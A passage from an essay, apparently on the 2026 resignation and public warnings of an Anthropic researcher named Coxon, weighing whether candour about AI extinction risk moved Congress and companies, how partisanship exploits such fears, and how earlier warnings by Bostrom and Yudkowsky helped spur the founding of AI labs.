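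The July letter offers a better comparison because it came only six weeks before Coxon's posts. When it appeared, most Americans already opposed data centres, and the Hugging Face attack was a week old. More than 1,100 people signed it, including the chief executive of Anthropic, while Coxon was one researcher whom Axios described as low-level. Yet Lichtenberg found that the political reaction to Coxon was faster and more bipartisan than to any earlier warning. The most obvious differences are that he explicitly warned of extinction, accused his employers and gave up his job. This is the best evidence in the series that candour made a difference.

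The comparison isn't conclusive, because the situation kept changing during those six weeks. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Altman and other OpenAI leaders issued their own warnings a few days before Coxon did. A person accusing his employer is also a better news story than a petition, however he words the accusation.

But Hubinger had already spoken candidly on the same subject in 2025, with much the same authority, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Candour alone didn't attract attention then, and a timely but mild letter in July attracted only a moderate amount. In September, candour and timing seem to have worked together. This pattern is drawn from a handful of cases, but it would explain why people who remember 2024 think warnings are useless and people who remember September think they are powerful.

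### How much credit candour deserves

Suppose Coxon's seven posts raised the chance that Congress would pass a strong AI law by the end of 2027 from 10 per cent to 15, which would be a remarkable effect. If no such law passed, which would still be 85 per cent likely, people would say he had sacrificed his job for nothing. If the law did pass, there would be a two in three chance that it would have passed without him, but people would probably give him the credit anyway. Whether the law passed would therefore be very weak evidence of whether he was right to speak.

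Evidence about how officials and managers made their decisions would be more useful. The case that candour made a difference would be strong if Cruz's staff began work on guardrails in the week of 9 September, or if the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act added its limits on capabilities after hearing from company researchers. It would be weak if those passages were already in drafts from August. Company managers' messages might show whether they were reacting to Coxon, to METR's investigation or to the fear that voters would turn on them.

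The measures that followed the warnings protect the public only if they can restrain companies. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous but can't stop a company from training it, and a company can leave a voluntary accord whenever it likes. If the only lasting result is that companies admit the danger more openly, the public is better informed but not obviously safer.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through Amodei's proposals in December and complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. When a chief executive agrees with the person who resigned, critics can't make progress by proving the danger is real, as they could with a company that denied it, and must persuade him or the government to act differently. Altman agreed with Leike after he resigned but carried on, and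 so far Amodei has carried on too, though with outside evaluators at Anthropic and a public commitment to go more slowly. Nobody can yet tell whether that commitment means anything, because that depends on how fast Anthropic advances in 2027 compared with how fast it could have.

### Fear as a weapon for partisans and rivals

People began arguing about Coxon himself almost at once. Marcus, who disagreed with him, complained that people apparently on the right had spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Coxon's warning also gave both sides of an existing quarrel more to argue about. Many of Trump's supporters already saw Amodei as a villain. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks had made that accusation in August, referring to the offices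 where Americans queue for driving licences.

Climate change shows how much damage partisanship can do. Once people treat belief in a danger as a sign of party loyalty, they respond less to further evidence. AI hadn't reached that point by December 2026. Cruz had voiced alarm alongside Sanders, and Trump had signed an accord, though it had little substance. Less encouragingly, the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican's name on it. A researcher who warns the public can't prevent partisanship, but she can make it less likely by briefing people in both parties and keeping her estimate of the danger separate from her opinion of the president.

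Rivals can exploit the suspicion that AI insiders' warnings are marketing, since voters who share it may oppose a good rule because Anthropic wants it.

### Warnings that drew people into building AI

The most serious criticism of public warnings is that they have sometimes led people to found the kind of companies they warned about. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Elon Musk recommended it and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman read it too. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. *On AI Doom* quotes Altman as saying the same year that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world"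 but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Altman has since given a similar account of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly any investors took the subject seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys teasing his critics and has an interest in suggesting that they share the responsibility, but DeepMind's founders did meet their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped create.

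Someone who is warned that a technology is dangerous also learns that it is powerful. If he believes both, he may want to stop it. But if he thinks nobody can, he may decide to build it himself so that somebody worse doesn't. Altman reasoned this way when he wrote to Musk in 2015, and Coxon found the same reasoning among his colleagues in 2026. Google already owned DeepMind by 2015, so powerful AI would have been built without OpenAI, though perhaps some years later.

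This history is a reason to be careful about whom one warns and what one asks of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned a few rich and ambitious people about something most investors considered science fiction. They gave those people a problem to work on but no law to support. Coxon warned the public, asked researchers to reconsider their work and suggested a ban.

Coxon also had much less power to attract newcomers, because investors already thought AI was important and by September 2026 were valuing Anthropic and OpenAI in the trillions. Governments are a greater worry, since an official who learns that superintelligence may be close might decide that his country must have it first. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence". But he had wanted American dominance in AI long before Coxon resigned, and that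 same month his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
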